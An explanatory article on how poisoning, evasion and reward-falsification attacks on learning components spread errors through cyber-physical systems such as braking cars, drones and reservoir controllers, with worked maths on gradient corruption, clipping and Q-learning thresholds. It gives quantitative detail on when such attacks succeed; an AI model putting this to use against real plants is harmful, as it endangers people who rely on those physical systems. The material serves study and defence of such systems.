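# How attacks on learning spread errors through cyber-physical systems

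## What does it mean to attack the learning of a cyber-physical system?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process and the software that controls it, joined in a feedback loop. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones, water-treatment plants and power grids. Many now contain learning components, whose behaviour depends on parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data. An attacker who tampers with the data or the fitting can make a machine act wrongly weeks later, without touching its sensors or brakes while it runs. In older and better-known attacks on control systems, the attacker instead falsifies sensor readings or commands during operation.

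Most research has studied the parts of these systems one at a time. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) point out in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* that real machines combine several learned models for tasks such as vision and planning, and that researchers still understand little about how an attack on one model alters the behaviour of the whole system. The effect depends on how an error travels around the loop.

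### The loop and its learning components

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Bulusu (2025) divides a cyber-physical system into a physical process (which control engineers call the plant), sensors, controllers, actuators and a communication network. Sensors measure the plant, the controller estimates its state from the measurements and computes a command, and actuators carry out the command. The plant's state then changes and the sensors measure it again. The next state is $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command and $w_k$ any outside disturbance. The command is $u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$, where $\hat{x}_k$ is the estimated state and $r_k$ the goal. The plant and controller form a closed loop, each responding to the other.

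*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) gives the example of an emergency braking system run in a driving simulator. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from a camera image. A separate controller takes that distance and the car's speed and outputs a braking force, 20 times a second. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Here the reward favours stopping between 1 and 3 metres short of the obstacle. In one run, the car started 98.03 metres from a stationary vehicle at 96.95 km/h and stopped 7 seconds later, 1.83 metres short of it.

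So learning handles both perception and control. It also detects anomalies. The distance network reconstructs each camera image, and an alarm sounds when the images and reconstructions stop matching over a run of frames. Other machines use learning for prediction. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to forecast the path of a small race car, so that a monitor could warn of a collision before it happened.

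In industrial plants, learning tends to sit further from the actuators. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and several partner agencies, describes uses at each level of a plant. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing. Supervisory systems use models to spot early signs of equipment faults, and site-wide systems use them to forecast maintenance. A model's position affects how an attack on it can do harm. A wrong output from a learned controller moves the plant at the next control step, whereas a wrong maintenance forecast usually has to pass through a person first. Corrupting an anomaly detector only removes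 a warning, which does harm if something else goes wrong.

### Learning before operation and during it

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), separates a training stage, in which an algorithm fits the model, from a deployment stage, in which the finished model receives new inputs. In poisoning, an adversary corrupts what the model learns from during training, whereas in evasion, the adversary crafts an input to fool the deployed model without changing the model itself.

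Cai and colleagues used an evasion attack on the braking car. They added a faint pattern to the camera images, computed to push the estimated distance towards 100 metres even when the obstacle was close, and the car crashed. Without the pattern, the same network gives a good estimate on the next frame. Poisoning would have changed the network's parameters, so the error would have appeared on ordinary images and continued after the adversary stopped. Backdoor attacks combine the two, because the adversary first trains the network to respond wrongly to a particular trigger, then presents that trigger during operation.

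NIST's two stages are harder to apply when a component keeps learning while the machine runs. The path predictor of Lin and colleagues does this to keep up with changing conditions. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between water-treatment detectors that learn once from archived plant records and those that keep adapting online, and they note that earlier poisoning research on industrial detectors had concentrated on the online kind. When a model learns from archived records, engineers can test it before release, and an adversary has to wait for the next retraining to try again. Online learning lets the adversary try again at every update, and engineers usually have no time to test each new version. It also lets the machine's behaviour shape the data it later learns from, so a car that has learned to brake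 late will collect images of late braking.

### Where corruption enters

Corruption is the change an adversary makes to the data, reward or update that a learner receives. It can enter at four main places, which require different kinds of access.

Many people and systems handle stored data before training. Ozbek and colleagues list archive exports, engineering workstations, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automated preprocessing. The adversary they consider knows which measurements the detector uses and roughly how engineers train it, and either inserts records of attacks into the archive of normal operation or adds noise to normal records. The number of records inserted or altered is at most 10% of the number in the clean archive. Some of this can also happen by accident, through a missing label or a careless merge of two files.

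Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, consider an operator who runs an experiment on a plant, records the commands and the resulting states, and uses this data to compute a controller. The adversary must read both the commands and the states but changes only the states, since the operator chose the commands and might notice a change in them. The adversary does not need a model of the plant, knowledge of the design method, or any contact with the plant, sensors or actuators during operation.

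Reward signals matter only in systems that use reinforcement learning. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the adversary reads the state, the action and the true reward at every step, and passes the learner a different reward. The main theory also assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the task. This level of access is much easier to imagine in a simulator supplied by someone else, which is the paper's practical example, than on a working machine.

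When many machines train one model together by sending updates to a server, an attacker can corrupt the model through those updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the standard assumptions that the adversary controls fewer than half of the machines, can read the current shared model, and can replace its own machines' updates with anything, while the server stays honest.

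Parameters can also go directly to a controller, for instance when an AI agent retunes it during operation. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) assumes an adversary who knows the plant and its normal control law, can read the parameters in transit, and can either overwrite them or corrupt the agent that produces them.

Full knowledge is a strong assumption that researchers make to find the worst case. NIST calls attacks that rely on it white-box. A system that survives a white-box attack also survives a less informed adversary with the same power to make changes. However, a successful white-box attack does not show how many real adversaries could carry it out.

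### From a corrupted datum to a broken limit

Suppose someone lengthens the recorded distances in part of the braking car's training data. The full chain then has six stages: a corrupted datum, a wrong update, a parameter error, a wrong action, a physical deviation and a breach of a safety limit. The false distances alter the updates that the training algorithm makes to the network's parameters. After training, the parameters differ from those that clean data would have given, and this difference is the parameter error. The network now overestimates distance, so the controller brakes too gently. The car is therefore closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be at each moment, and it may hit the obstacle.

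Some attacks enter the chain at a later step. An adversary can introduce a false update without corrupting any data, or create the parameter error directly by overwriting a controller's parameters. In Bulusu's shorter vocabulary for the physical end of the chain, a fault in a signal becomes an error in the estimated state, and the error becomes a failure when it violates a condition that safety depends on.

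An error can shrink or grow at every link. At the first link, if a learner averages 1,000 recorded distances and one of them is wrong by 50 metres, its estimate shifts by only 5 centimetres. If the learner instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new value, the same error shifts the estimate by 5 metres.

A small error in an estimate can abruptly change what a system does. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a lane-keeping car that could brake hard whenever its estimated sideways distance from the lane's centre passes a threshold. An error of one centimetre makes no difference in mid-lane, but at the threshold it can determine whether the car brakes hard or not at all.

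The physical link depends on the shape of the error as much as its size. Suppose the braking car always stops when its estimated distance is 1.83 metres. If the network overestimates every distance by 10%, it is wrong by almost 10 metres at the start, but the error shrinks as the car approaches. The car brakes harder towards the end and, if the brakes have force in reserve, stops about 1.66 metres away. If the network instead adds a constant 2 metres, the initial error is about a fifth as large, but the car crashes.

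Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings, the pole stayed up even though the cart's motion became very different from anything in training, but the controller did worse under stronger gravity and over one range of pole lengths. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* that a class of self-driving vehicles remains stable even though perception sometimes misses objects and returns noisy measurements. Neither result involves an adversary. The pole results are averages over 100 simulations, and Yan and colleagues treat the errors as random, whereas an attacker would look for the setting or sequence of errors that does the most damage.

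Bulusu shows how a small error can grow with the example of a drone attacked by a single acoustic tone. The tone makes the drone's gyroscope resonate, which slightly biases its measured rate of turn. The bias passes through the state estimate into the controller, and the drone eventually loses stability. This attack enters through a sensor, but a wrong parameter in the estimator could pass a similar bias to the controller.

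### The terms that measure an error

A system is stable if errors die away, or at least stay bounded while disturbances stay bounded. If a loop multiplies every deviation by 0.9 at each step, a deviation of 10 centimetres shrinks to 1.2 centimetres after 20 steps, which take one second in the braking car. With a factor of 1.05, the same deviation grows to about 27 centimetres in that time.

Most machines have several state variables, such as position, speed and angle, so a matrix replaces the single factor. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along certain directions. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and a linear loop that runs in discrete steps is stable when it is below 1. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and −0.5 has a spectral radius of 0.9, so its loop is stable.

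A contraction is a map that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it from any starting point leads to the same fixed point. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 takes 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and takes 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5. Both sequences approach 6. When a learning update is a contraction, a single error fades over the error-free updates that follow.

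The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can multiply a change in its input. If a brake controller has a constant of 0.5 (in m/s² per metre), a distance error of 0.4 metres changes the commanded deceleration by at most 0.2 m/s². Constants multiply along a chain, so if an estimator with a constant of 3 feeds that controller, the combined bound is 1.5. The actual change may be far smaller than the bound. The lane-keeping car that brakes at a threshold has no finite constant, because an arbitrarily small change in its input can change whether it brakes.

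Safety is a separate requirement from stability. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the word to mean physical safety, as distinct from information security. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety formally for plants with a neural-network controller. From every permitted starting state, the system must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state at any step. For the braking car, the goal is to be at rest 1 to 3 metres from the obstacle, and the unsafe states are those with no distance left. Safety can also be a matter of degree. Lin and colleagues require the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and they score a run by its smallest remaining margin. A run that reaches 9 degrees and 1.9 units has margins of 3 degrees and 0.5 units, so it scores 0.5.

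A stable loop can still be unsafe, because stability only requires a deviation to die out eventually, while a safety limit must hold at every step. For example, suppose a loop has two state variables, $p$ and $q$, and each step replaces $p$ by $0.9p + 5q$ and $q$ by $0.8q$. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so the loop is stable. But if it starts with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, $p$ jumps to 5, climbs to about 13.5 at the sixth step, and only then begins to fall. This would break a safety limit of 10 on $p$. The overshoot could not happen if the loop were a contraction towards rest, because every step would then bring the state closer to rest. Eslami and Yu found a much larger effect in a simulated vehicle's steering. After a malicious change to the controller, the system was still stable, with a spectral radius of 0.908, but a deviation could grow to 244 times its initial size, compared with about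 3 times before the change.

An unstable loop can also produce only a small deviation if the run is short. When a deviation grows by 1% a step, the loop is unstable, but over the braking car's 140 steps 1 centimetre grows to only about 4 centimetres.

The safety tolerance threshold is the largest error in a component for which the system provably stays within its safety limits. Suppose that the braking car, given exact distances, always stops at least 1 metre short, and that each metre of constant overestimate reduces that gap by 1 metre. Any constant overestimate below 1 metre is then tolerable. The distance network of Cai and colleagues had an average error of 0.40 metres on its test images, but this doesn't prove that the network stays within the threshold, because its largest error could be much higher than the average. A poisoned network can keep a low average error while making large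 errors on the few images that matter.

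## How does a corrupted update become a lasting error in a model?

Most learning components fit their parameters by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, its gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and each update moves the parameters a small step downhill. An adversary who alters the data therefore changes the gradient and the update. Whether the resulting parameter error lasts depends mainly on how strongly later gradients correct it.

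### The corrupted-gradient recursion

Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, whose best value is $\theta^*$, and a quadratic loss $\tfrac{1}{2}m(\theta-\theta^*)^2$. The curvature $m$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The clean gradient is $m e$, where $e = \theta - \theta^*$ is the parameter error. If the adversary adds a corruption $d_k$ to the gradient at step $k$, and the learning rate $a$ scales the step, the update is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - a(m e_k + d_k)$. Subtracting $\theta^*$ from both sides gives

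$$e_{k+1} = (1 - am)\,e_k - a\,d_k.$$

A clean update is a contraction when $0 < am \le 1$, which holds in every case below except the flat one.

The error from a single corrupted update therefore fades. With $a = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, each update keeps 90% of the existing error. One corruption of −0.6 creates an error of 0.06, and ten clean updates shrink it to 0.021.

Sustained corruption does not fade. If the corruption can be as large as $D$ at every step, repeated use of the recursion gives

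$$|e_k| \le (1-am)^k|e_0| + \frac{D}{m}\left[1-(1-am)^k\right].$$

The initial error decays, and the remaining error can approach $D/m$, where the clean gradient exactly cancels the corruption. An adversary can drive the error towards this limit by pushing in the same direction at every update. With $D = 0.6$ and no initial error, the error after successive updates is 0.06, 0.114, 0.163 and so on, approaching 0.6. Suppose the rest of the machine can tolerate an error of 0.5. The error is just below 0.5 after the 17th update and reaches 0.51 after the 18th. If the attack stops there, 23 clean updates bring the error below 0.05.

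In a flat direction, where $m = 0$, nothing pushes the parameter back. The same corruption adds 0.06 at every update, so the error passes 0.5 at the 9th update, reaches 6 at the 100th and has no limit. When the attack ends, the error stays at the size it has reached. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.01, the limit is 60, and the error takes about 700 clean updates to halve after the attack.

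### Directions that the data barely determine

A real model has many parameters, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. For a quadratic loss, the recursion holds separately along each principal direction of curvature. In ordinary regression, the curvature along a direction is the average squared size of the inputs in that direction. The loss therefore barely changes with a detector's weight on a valve that operators almost never open.

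Errors in such directions are hard to detect. Gibson and Acharya (2025) show in *Regret Analysis* that when a model learns from a stream of measurements, its predictions can converge to the true outputs without its parameters converging to the true parameters. For the parameters to converge too, the inputs must keep varying in every direction within each window of time, a condition control engineers call persistent excitation. Without it, an adversary could build up an error that doesn't affect predictions on ordinary data and appears only when someone opens the valve.

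Control engineers have long worried about parameter drift, though usually drift caused by disturbances and imperfect models. Gibson and Acharya recall that an experimental X-15 aircraft with an early adaptive controller crashed in 1967, and that decades of work on robust adaptation followed. One remedy from that work is a leaky update, which also pulls the parameters towards zero whenever they leave a permitted set. Gibson and Acharya prove that this keeps the parameters bounded under any bounded disturbance. In the recursion, a constant leak of strength $s$ raises the curvature from $m$ to $m+s$. In the flat direction above, a leak of 0.1 would cap the error caused by the attack at 6. However, a constant leak also causes a permanent error on clean data. If the curvature is 1 and the right value is 2, the same leak makes the parameter settle at about 1.82. Applying the leak only outside the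 permitted set avoids this error, but then the adversary can move the parameters freely within the set.

Weak directions also matter when a model learns a series of tasks. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse learners that fit each new dataset while a penalty keeps their parameters close to the previous values. In a simplified case, they find that the attack's contribution to the error under an existing method depends on the single direction about which the data are least informative. They reduce this contribution by choosing a penalty that spreads the sensitivity over several directions.

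### What survives bounded corruption

Learners usually estimate each gradient from a small random sample of the data, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Its standard guarantees assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true gradient. Even bounded corruption breaks this assumption if its average is not zero. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes how an adversary can do this without changing any data, by ordering clean batches so that their gradients err in the direction opposite to the true gradient.

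A constant corruption moves the fixed point of the recursion but leaves the factor $1-am$ unchanged, so the learner still converges at the usual speed, but to the wrong value. An engineer who watches only for parameters that fail to settle would see nothing unusual. In *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) prove a more general version for losses whose gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. If the corruption is at most $D$, the excess loss falls to a floor that includes the term $D^2/2m$, where $m$ now measures how fast the gradient grows. In the worked case this term is 0.18, which equals the loss at an error of 0.6. Random noise adds a separate term, which shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

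Ajalloeian and Stich also show that the learner can still reach the exact optimum if the corruption is always smaller than the true gradient by at least a fixed proportion. For example, if the corruption can cancel at most 60% of the true gradient, the factor in the worked case rises from 0.9 to 0.96, and the error still shrinks toward zero. To meet this condition, the adversary would have to reduce the corruption as the model approached the optimum.

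In Hu and Duan's analysis, convergence also depends on whether the adversary's changes average to zero. If an adversary poisons a fixed share of all tasks with changes that have a non-zero average, there are problems where no method in the family they study can guarantee convergence, even when each change is small. If the changes are bounded and average to zero, the learner can still converge, because over many tasks the changes act like extra noise. When the adversary poisons only a fixed number of tasks, Hu and Duan prove that a learner that checks for and discards suspicious updates converges even if the changes are very large.

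Whether the error stays bounded depends on the shape of the loss. In an example from Ajalloeian and Stich, the loss is V-shaped with a rounded bottom, so the clean gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude. A constant corruption of −2 outweighs the clean gradient everywhere beyond the bottom, so the parameter moves away from the minimum forever at any learning rate.

A similar limit arises when a program learns a feedback controller. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, gives the example of a plant whose state changes at the commanded rate, where the command is $-k$ times the state. The total cost of the deviations and commands is $(1+k^2)/2k$, which is lowest at $k=1$. For larger $k$, the gradient of the cost stays below 0.5, however large $k$ becomes. If learning takes small steps, a constant corruption of 0.3 in the gradient that pushes $k$ upwards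 makes it settle at about 1.58, where the cost is 11% above the minimum. A corruption of 0.6 makes $k$ grow without limit. For the general problem with a linear plant and quadratic costs, Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2023), in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows*, prove that the learner ends up close to the optimum if the gradient errors are small enough, a condition that the example shows is necessary.

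### Losses with several minima

The loss of a neural network usually has many minima. Each lies in a basin, the region from which clean training leads to that minimum, and bounded corruption can move a model from one basin to another. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{4}(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at 1 and −1, where 1 is the right answer, and a ridge between them at 0. Between 0 and 1, the size of the clean gradient never exceeds about 0.385. With small steps, a constant corruption of 0.3 toward the ridge therefore moves the parameter from 1 only to 0.79, and it returns to 1 when the attack stops. A corruption of 0.4 pushes the parameter over the ridge if it lasts long enough. Clean updates then move it to −1 and keep it there, so the error remains after the attack ends.

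How easily this happens in a real network depends on when the disturbance occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, perturbed one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different basins, but the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. In a loss with one minimum, by contrast, late corruption matters most, because later updates shrink earlier errors. In the worked case, an error introduced 50 updates before the end shrinks to half a per cent of its original size.

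Both copies reached similar performance, so the experiment does not show that an early disturbance makes a network worse. The perturbations were either random or imitated one extra training step, and an adversary would still have to find a basin with harmful behaviour and steer the model into it. Kwok and colleagues found that wider or shallower networks, and a learning rate that rises gradually at the start, made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, so a component fine-tuned from a trusted model is probably harder to divert this way than one trained from scratch.

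### How a smooth error produces a sudden failure

In 2023, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti published an early theoretical account of attacks on online learners. In their set-up, a fixed "teacher" model supplies the correct labels, and a "student" model learns from them as the data arrive. An adversary alters the labels before they reach the student in order to steer it. For simple linear students, they calculated where learning settles and proved that accuracy drops abruptly when the attack strength passes a critical value.

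Such a jump can occur even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the teacher's output equals the input $x$, the student's output is $\theta x$, and only the sign of the output matters. The adversary blends a share $s$ of the opposite label into every label, so the student receives $(1-2s)x$ and settles at $\theta = 1-2s$. The parameter error, $2s$, grows smoothly with the attack. But the student's sign flips only when $s$ passes one half, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero at that point, with no earlier decline to warn someone who monitors only accuracy.

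Margiotta and colleagues then attacked more complex learners on real data, and the results supported the theory. Greedy attacks, in which the attacker chooses each change for its immediate effect, were very efficient, especially when data arrived in small batches.

Later work puts tighter limits on the adversary. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers an adversary who can only flip labels and has a limited budget, and proves that greedy choices are optimal within each pass through the data. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) approach the problem from the defender's side by computing an upper limit on the long-run damage from any adversary who watches the learner and adapts, given a fixed probability that each data point is poisoned. For linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every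 attack they tried did less damage than this limit. Other methods compute an interval for every trained parameter.

### Learning rate, batch size and clipping

A lower learning rate slows the attack but does not change the final error. If $a$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the worked case, the error first passes 0.5 at the 179th update instead of the 18th, but it still tends to 0.6. Learning from clean data slows just as much, so halving an existing error takes 69 updates instead of 7. Engineers can also let the rate shrink over time, which averages out random noise but leaves a constant bias in place. A component that must follow a changing plant cannot let its rate shrink to zero, because it would stop adapting.

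The best learning rate and regularisation strength depend on how much clean performance an engineer will give up for protection against attacks. Regularisation pulls the parameters towards zero, as a leak does. Bose and colleagues choose both settings by minimising the expected clean loss plus a weighted bound on the damage from an attack. In their tests, poor choices made the learner much more vulnerable to attack.

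A larger batch dilutes a single bad example because the update averages over more examples. But if the adversary controls 5% of the data, about 5% of a large batch is poisoned too, so the average corruption is the same. Increasing the batch size therefore reduces noise and isolated errors but not a steady bias. Larger batches also require more computation per update and make an online learner wait longer for each update.

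Clipping limits the influence of any one gradient. If a gradient $g$ is longer than a chosen length $\lambda$, the learner shortens it to $\lambda$ and keeps its direction, so with step size $a$ no update can move the parameters by more than $a\lambda$. With $a = 0.1$, a false gradient of 1,000 would move a parameter by 100 without clipping, but only by 0.1 if clipped at $\lambda = 1$. If the adversary replaces one gradient in ten and the curvature is 1, the average error settles at about 0.11, however large the false gradients are.

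Clipping does much less against a small corruption of every gradient. In the worked case, no gradient is longer than 0.6, so clipping at 1 has no effect. With clipping at 0.3, the error passes 0.5 only three updates later, at the 21st instead of the 18th, and it still tends to 0.6.

Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, prove how well clipping can work when an adversary replaces at most $q$ of $T$ gradients with anything at all. They assume a convex loss (one with no separate basins) and a learning rate that falls steadily during training. When the noise has finite variance, the excess loss at the end is, with high probability, at most a constant times

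$$LR^2\,\frac{\ell+q}{T} + \sigma R\sqrt{\frac{\ell+q}{T}},$$

where $L$ limits the curvature, $R$ limits the starting distance from the optimum, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\ell$ grows slowly with the confidence required. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the gradients, longer training does not remove the error. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error that grows with the square root of that share, so four times as many false gradients can mean twice the damage. The constants in the upper bound are 1,024 and 256, which makes it more useful for showing how the damage grows than for setting a tolerance on a particular machine.

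Even without an attack, clipping can cause errors by limiting the influence of rare but important data. Suppose a learner estimates an average from readings that are 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. The true average is 1, but with gradients clipped at 1, the estimate settles near 0.11 because clipping limits the influence of each large reading. In a braking system, the rare readings might come from emergency stops. Jiang and colleagues limit this bias by choosing the clipping level based on the noise, the curvature, the length of training and the number of false gradients, so the defender needs an upper bound on that number in advance.

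Clipping also becomes weaker as models grow. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) explains that in a model with $n$ parameters, only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of an honest gradient's length may lie in the useful direction, while an adversary can put the whole clipped length into one harmful direction. Each poisoned example can then count for as much as $\sqrt{n}$ honest ones, so 100 poisoned examples can roughly offset 10,000 honest ones once the model has about 10,000 parameters. The proof assumes that honest gradients spread evenly in all directions, and it covers clipped averaging and one other robust form of averaging. It is still a conjecture that every reasonable way of combining gradients has the same weakness.

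## What does corrupted reward do to reinforcement learning?

Unlike a model trained on labelled data, a reinforcement learner produces part of each training target itself. It adds the reward it has just received to its own estimate of future rewards, so a false reward in one state can change the learned value of every state that leads there. How far the error spreads depends on how heavily the learner discounts future rewards.

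### Q-values and the Bellman operator

At each step, the learner takes an action $u$ in a state $x$, receives a reward $r(x,u)$ and moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $p(x'|x,u)$. Some papers use costs, which are negative rewards. A policy chooses an action in each state. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

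The Q-value $Q^*(x,u)$ is the total discounted reward for taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(x,u) = r(x,u) + \gamma \sum_{x'} p(x'|x,u)\,\max_v Q^*(x',v).$$

The right-hand side is also an operator that turns any table of guessed Q-values into a new table. This Bellman operator is a contraction. Suppose two tables differ by at most 1 in any entry. Their maxima over the actions in any state then differ by at most 1, and so do the averages of those maxima over the next states. The operator multiplies these averages by $\gamma$ and adds the rewards, which are the same for both tables and cancel in the difference. The new tables therefore differ by at most $\gamma$ in any entry. The operator's only fixed point is $Q^*$.

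A learner usually doesn't know the probabilities. The Q-learning algorithm uses one observed step at a time, moving the old value a fraction $a$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-a)\,Q(x,u) + a\left[r + \gamma \max_v Q(x',v)\right].$$

If the learner keeps visiting every state and action, and $a$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$.

### Consistent falsification

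In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) study an adversary who sends the same false cost every time the learner takes a given action in a given state. They call this attack stealthy because it is hard to detect. The contraction argument works for any set of costs, so the operator with false costs still contracts by $\gamma$ and has one fixed point. Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning converges to this point, so the learner converges normally but to the wrong answer, as it does under a constant corruption of gradients.

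A short calculation limits how far the fixed point can move. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change to any reward and $E$ the largest resulting change to any Q-value. The false rewards contribute at most $\Delta$ directly, and the errors in the next states' values contribute at most $\gamma E$. So $E \le \Delta + \gamma E$, which gives

$$E \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A falsification can grow tenfold when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a hundredfold when it is 0.99. The quantity $1-\gamma$ plays the same role as the curvature $m$ in the limit $D/m$ for corrupted gradients, since both measure how strongly clean updates correct an error.

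Adding $\Delta$ to every reward raises every Q-value by exactly this maximum, so it changes no decisions. To change the policy, an adversary has to alter the difference between two actions' Q-values.

### Why the policy can jump

The learned Q-values change continuously with the falsified reward, but the policy depends only on which action has the highest Q-value in each state. The policy therefore stays the same until another action's Q-value overtakes the highest one, and then changes abruptly. If the best two actions in a state have almost equal Q-values, a tiny error in the reward can be enough to change the policy.

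Huang and Zhu define a robust region around the true costs. Its radius is the distance from the true Q-table to the nearest table that would produce the adversary's policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. No falsification smaller than this radius can make the learner adopt that policy.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, in one state, the best action has a Q-value of 10 and the alternative has 9. The smallest change that makes them equal moves both to 9.5, so the distance to the other policy is 0.5. Multiplying this distance by one minus the discount factor, or 0.1, gives 0.05, so falsifying the reward by less than 0.05 cannot force the agent to switch actions.

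Whether a slightly larger falsification succeeds depends on where the actions lead. If the two actions lead to separate futures that never rejoin, the adversary can close the gap by subtracting 0.05 from every reward on one side and adding 0.05 to every reward on the other, because these changes add up to 0.5 on each side over time. If both actions lead immediately to the same next state, only the two immediate rewards affect the gap, so the adversary must change each by 0.5.

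Huang and Zhu's example is a program that learns when to open the turbine valve of a hydroelectric reservoir. The program distinguishes three water levels and uses a discount factor of 0.8. Keeping the valve shut when the reservoir is full costs 30 per step, because the reservoir could overflow, while opening it earns 5. With true costs, the program learns to open the valve at the high and middle levels and shut it at the low level. The adversary wants the valve to stay shut when the reservoir is full. At that level, the long-run cost is −26.61 for opening the valve and 8.71 for shutting it, a gap of 35.32. Multiplying half this gap, 17.66, by 0.2 (one minus the discount factor) gives a robust region of 3.532.

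That region is very conservative in this case. Solving the reservoir's equations shows that a consistent attack must change some cost by at least 17.66, five times the region's limit, because shutting the valve for one step mostly delays what would have happened anyway. But an attack that passes that point has severe consequences. In the model, a full reservoir with the valve shut stays full, so the true long-run cost from there rises from about −27 to 150.

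The adversary can cause harm in one state by falsifying the cost in another. In a variant of the example, Huang and Zhu changed only the cost at the middle level, which made the program open the valve at the low level, when the reservoir needed to store water.

If a program only estimates the value of a fixed policy, no such jump can occur during learning. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Huang and Zhu show that in temporal-difference learning, a common method for this task, the error caused by false costs is at most a constant times the size of the attack. A jump becomes possible again if someone later uses those estimates to choose between actions.

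### Thresholds for an adaptive adversary

An adversary who watches the learner can choose a different false reward at each step, so the learner may never converge. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves that the learner's Q-values still end up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, where $\Delta$ is the most the adversary can add to or subtract from any reward. The proof compares the attacked learner with two imaginary learners that experience the same states and actions, one always receiving $\Delta$ too much reward and the other $\Delta$ too little. Both of these converge because the error in their rewards is constant, and the attacked learner's Q-values always lie between theirs.

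This bound gives a safe threshold, which is the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/2$. If $\Delta$ is below this threshold, the learner eventually settles on the optimal policy, however the adversary varies the rewards. A second threshold, which may be higher, applies to a particular target policy and uses the largest gap between the optimal action and the adversary's preferred action in any state. If $\Delta$ is below this second threshold, the adversary cannot maintain the whole target policy but may still stop the learner from settling on the optimal one.

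Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can succeed when $\Delta$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/2$ times the largest gap. In the worked case, an attack is guaranteed to fail if $\Delta$ is below 0.05, and success is guaranteed above 0.95. Between these values, the outcome depends on the task. However, if the adversary can falsify every reward, changes just above 0.5 are always enough to switch the action in that one state.

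The test problem was a chain of five states in which the learner should walk right to a goal, but the adversary wanted it to walk into the wall at the left end. Attacks were guaranteed to fail below a threshold of 0.0069 and to succeed above 0.132. They also succeeded at 0.1, so the upper threshold was not tight.

Adapting mainly makes an attack faster. With $\Delta = 0.2$, a consistent attack left the learner off the target policy for an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with $\Delta = 1$ reduced this to about 30. It steered the learner towards the states where its actions were to be changed, whereas a consistent attack relies on random exploration to reach them. At $\Delta = 0.1$, the adaptive attacks no longer had this advantage.

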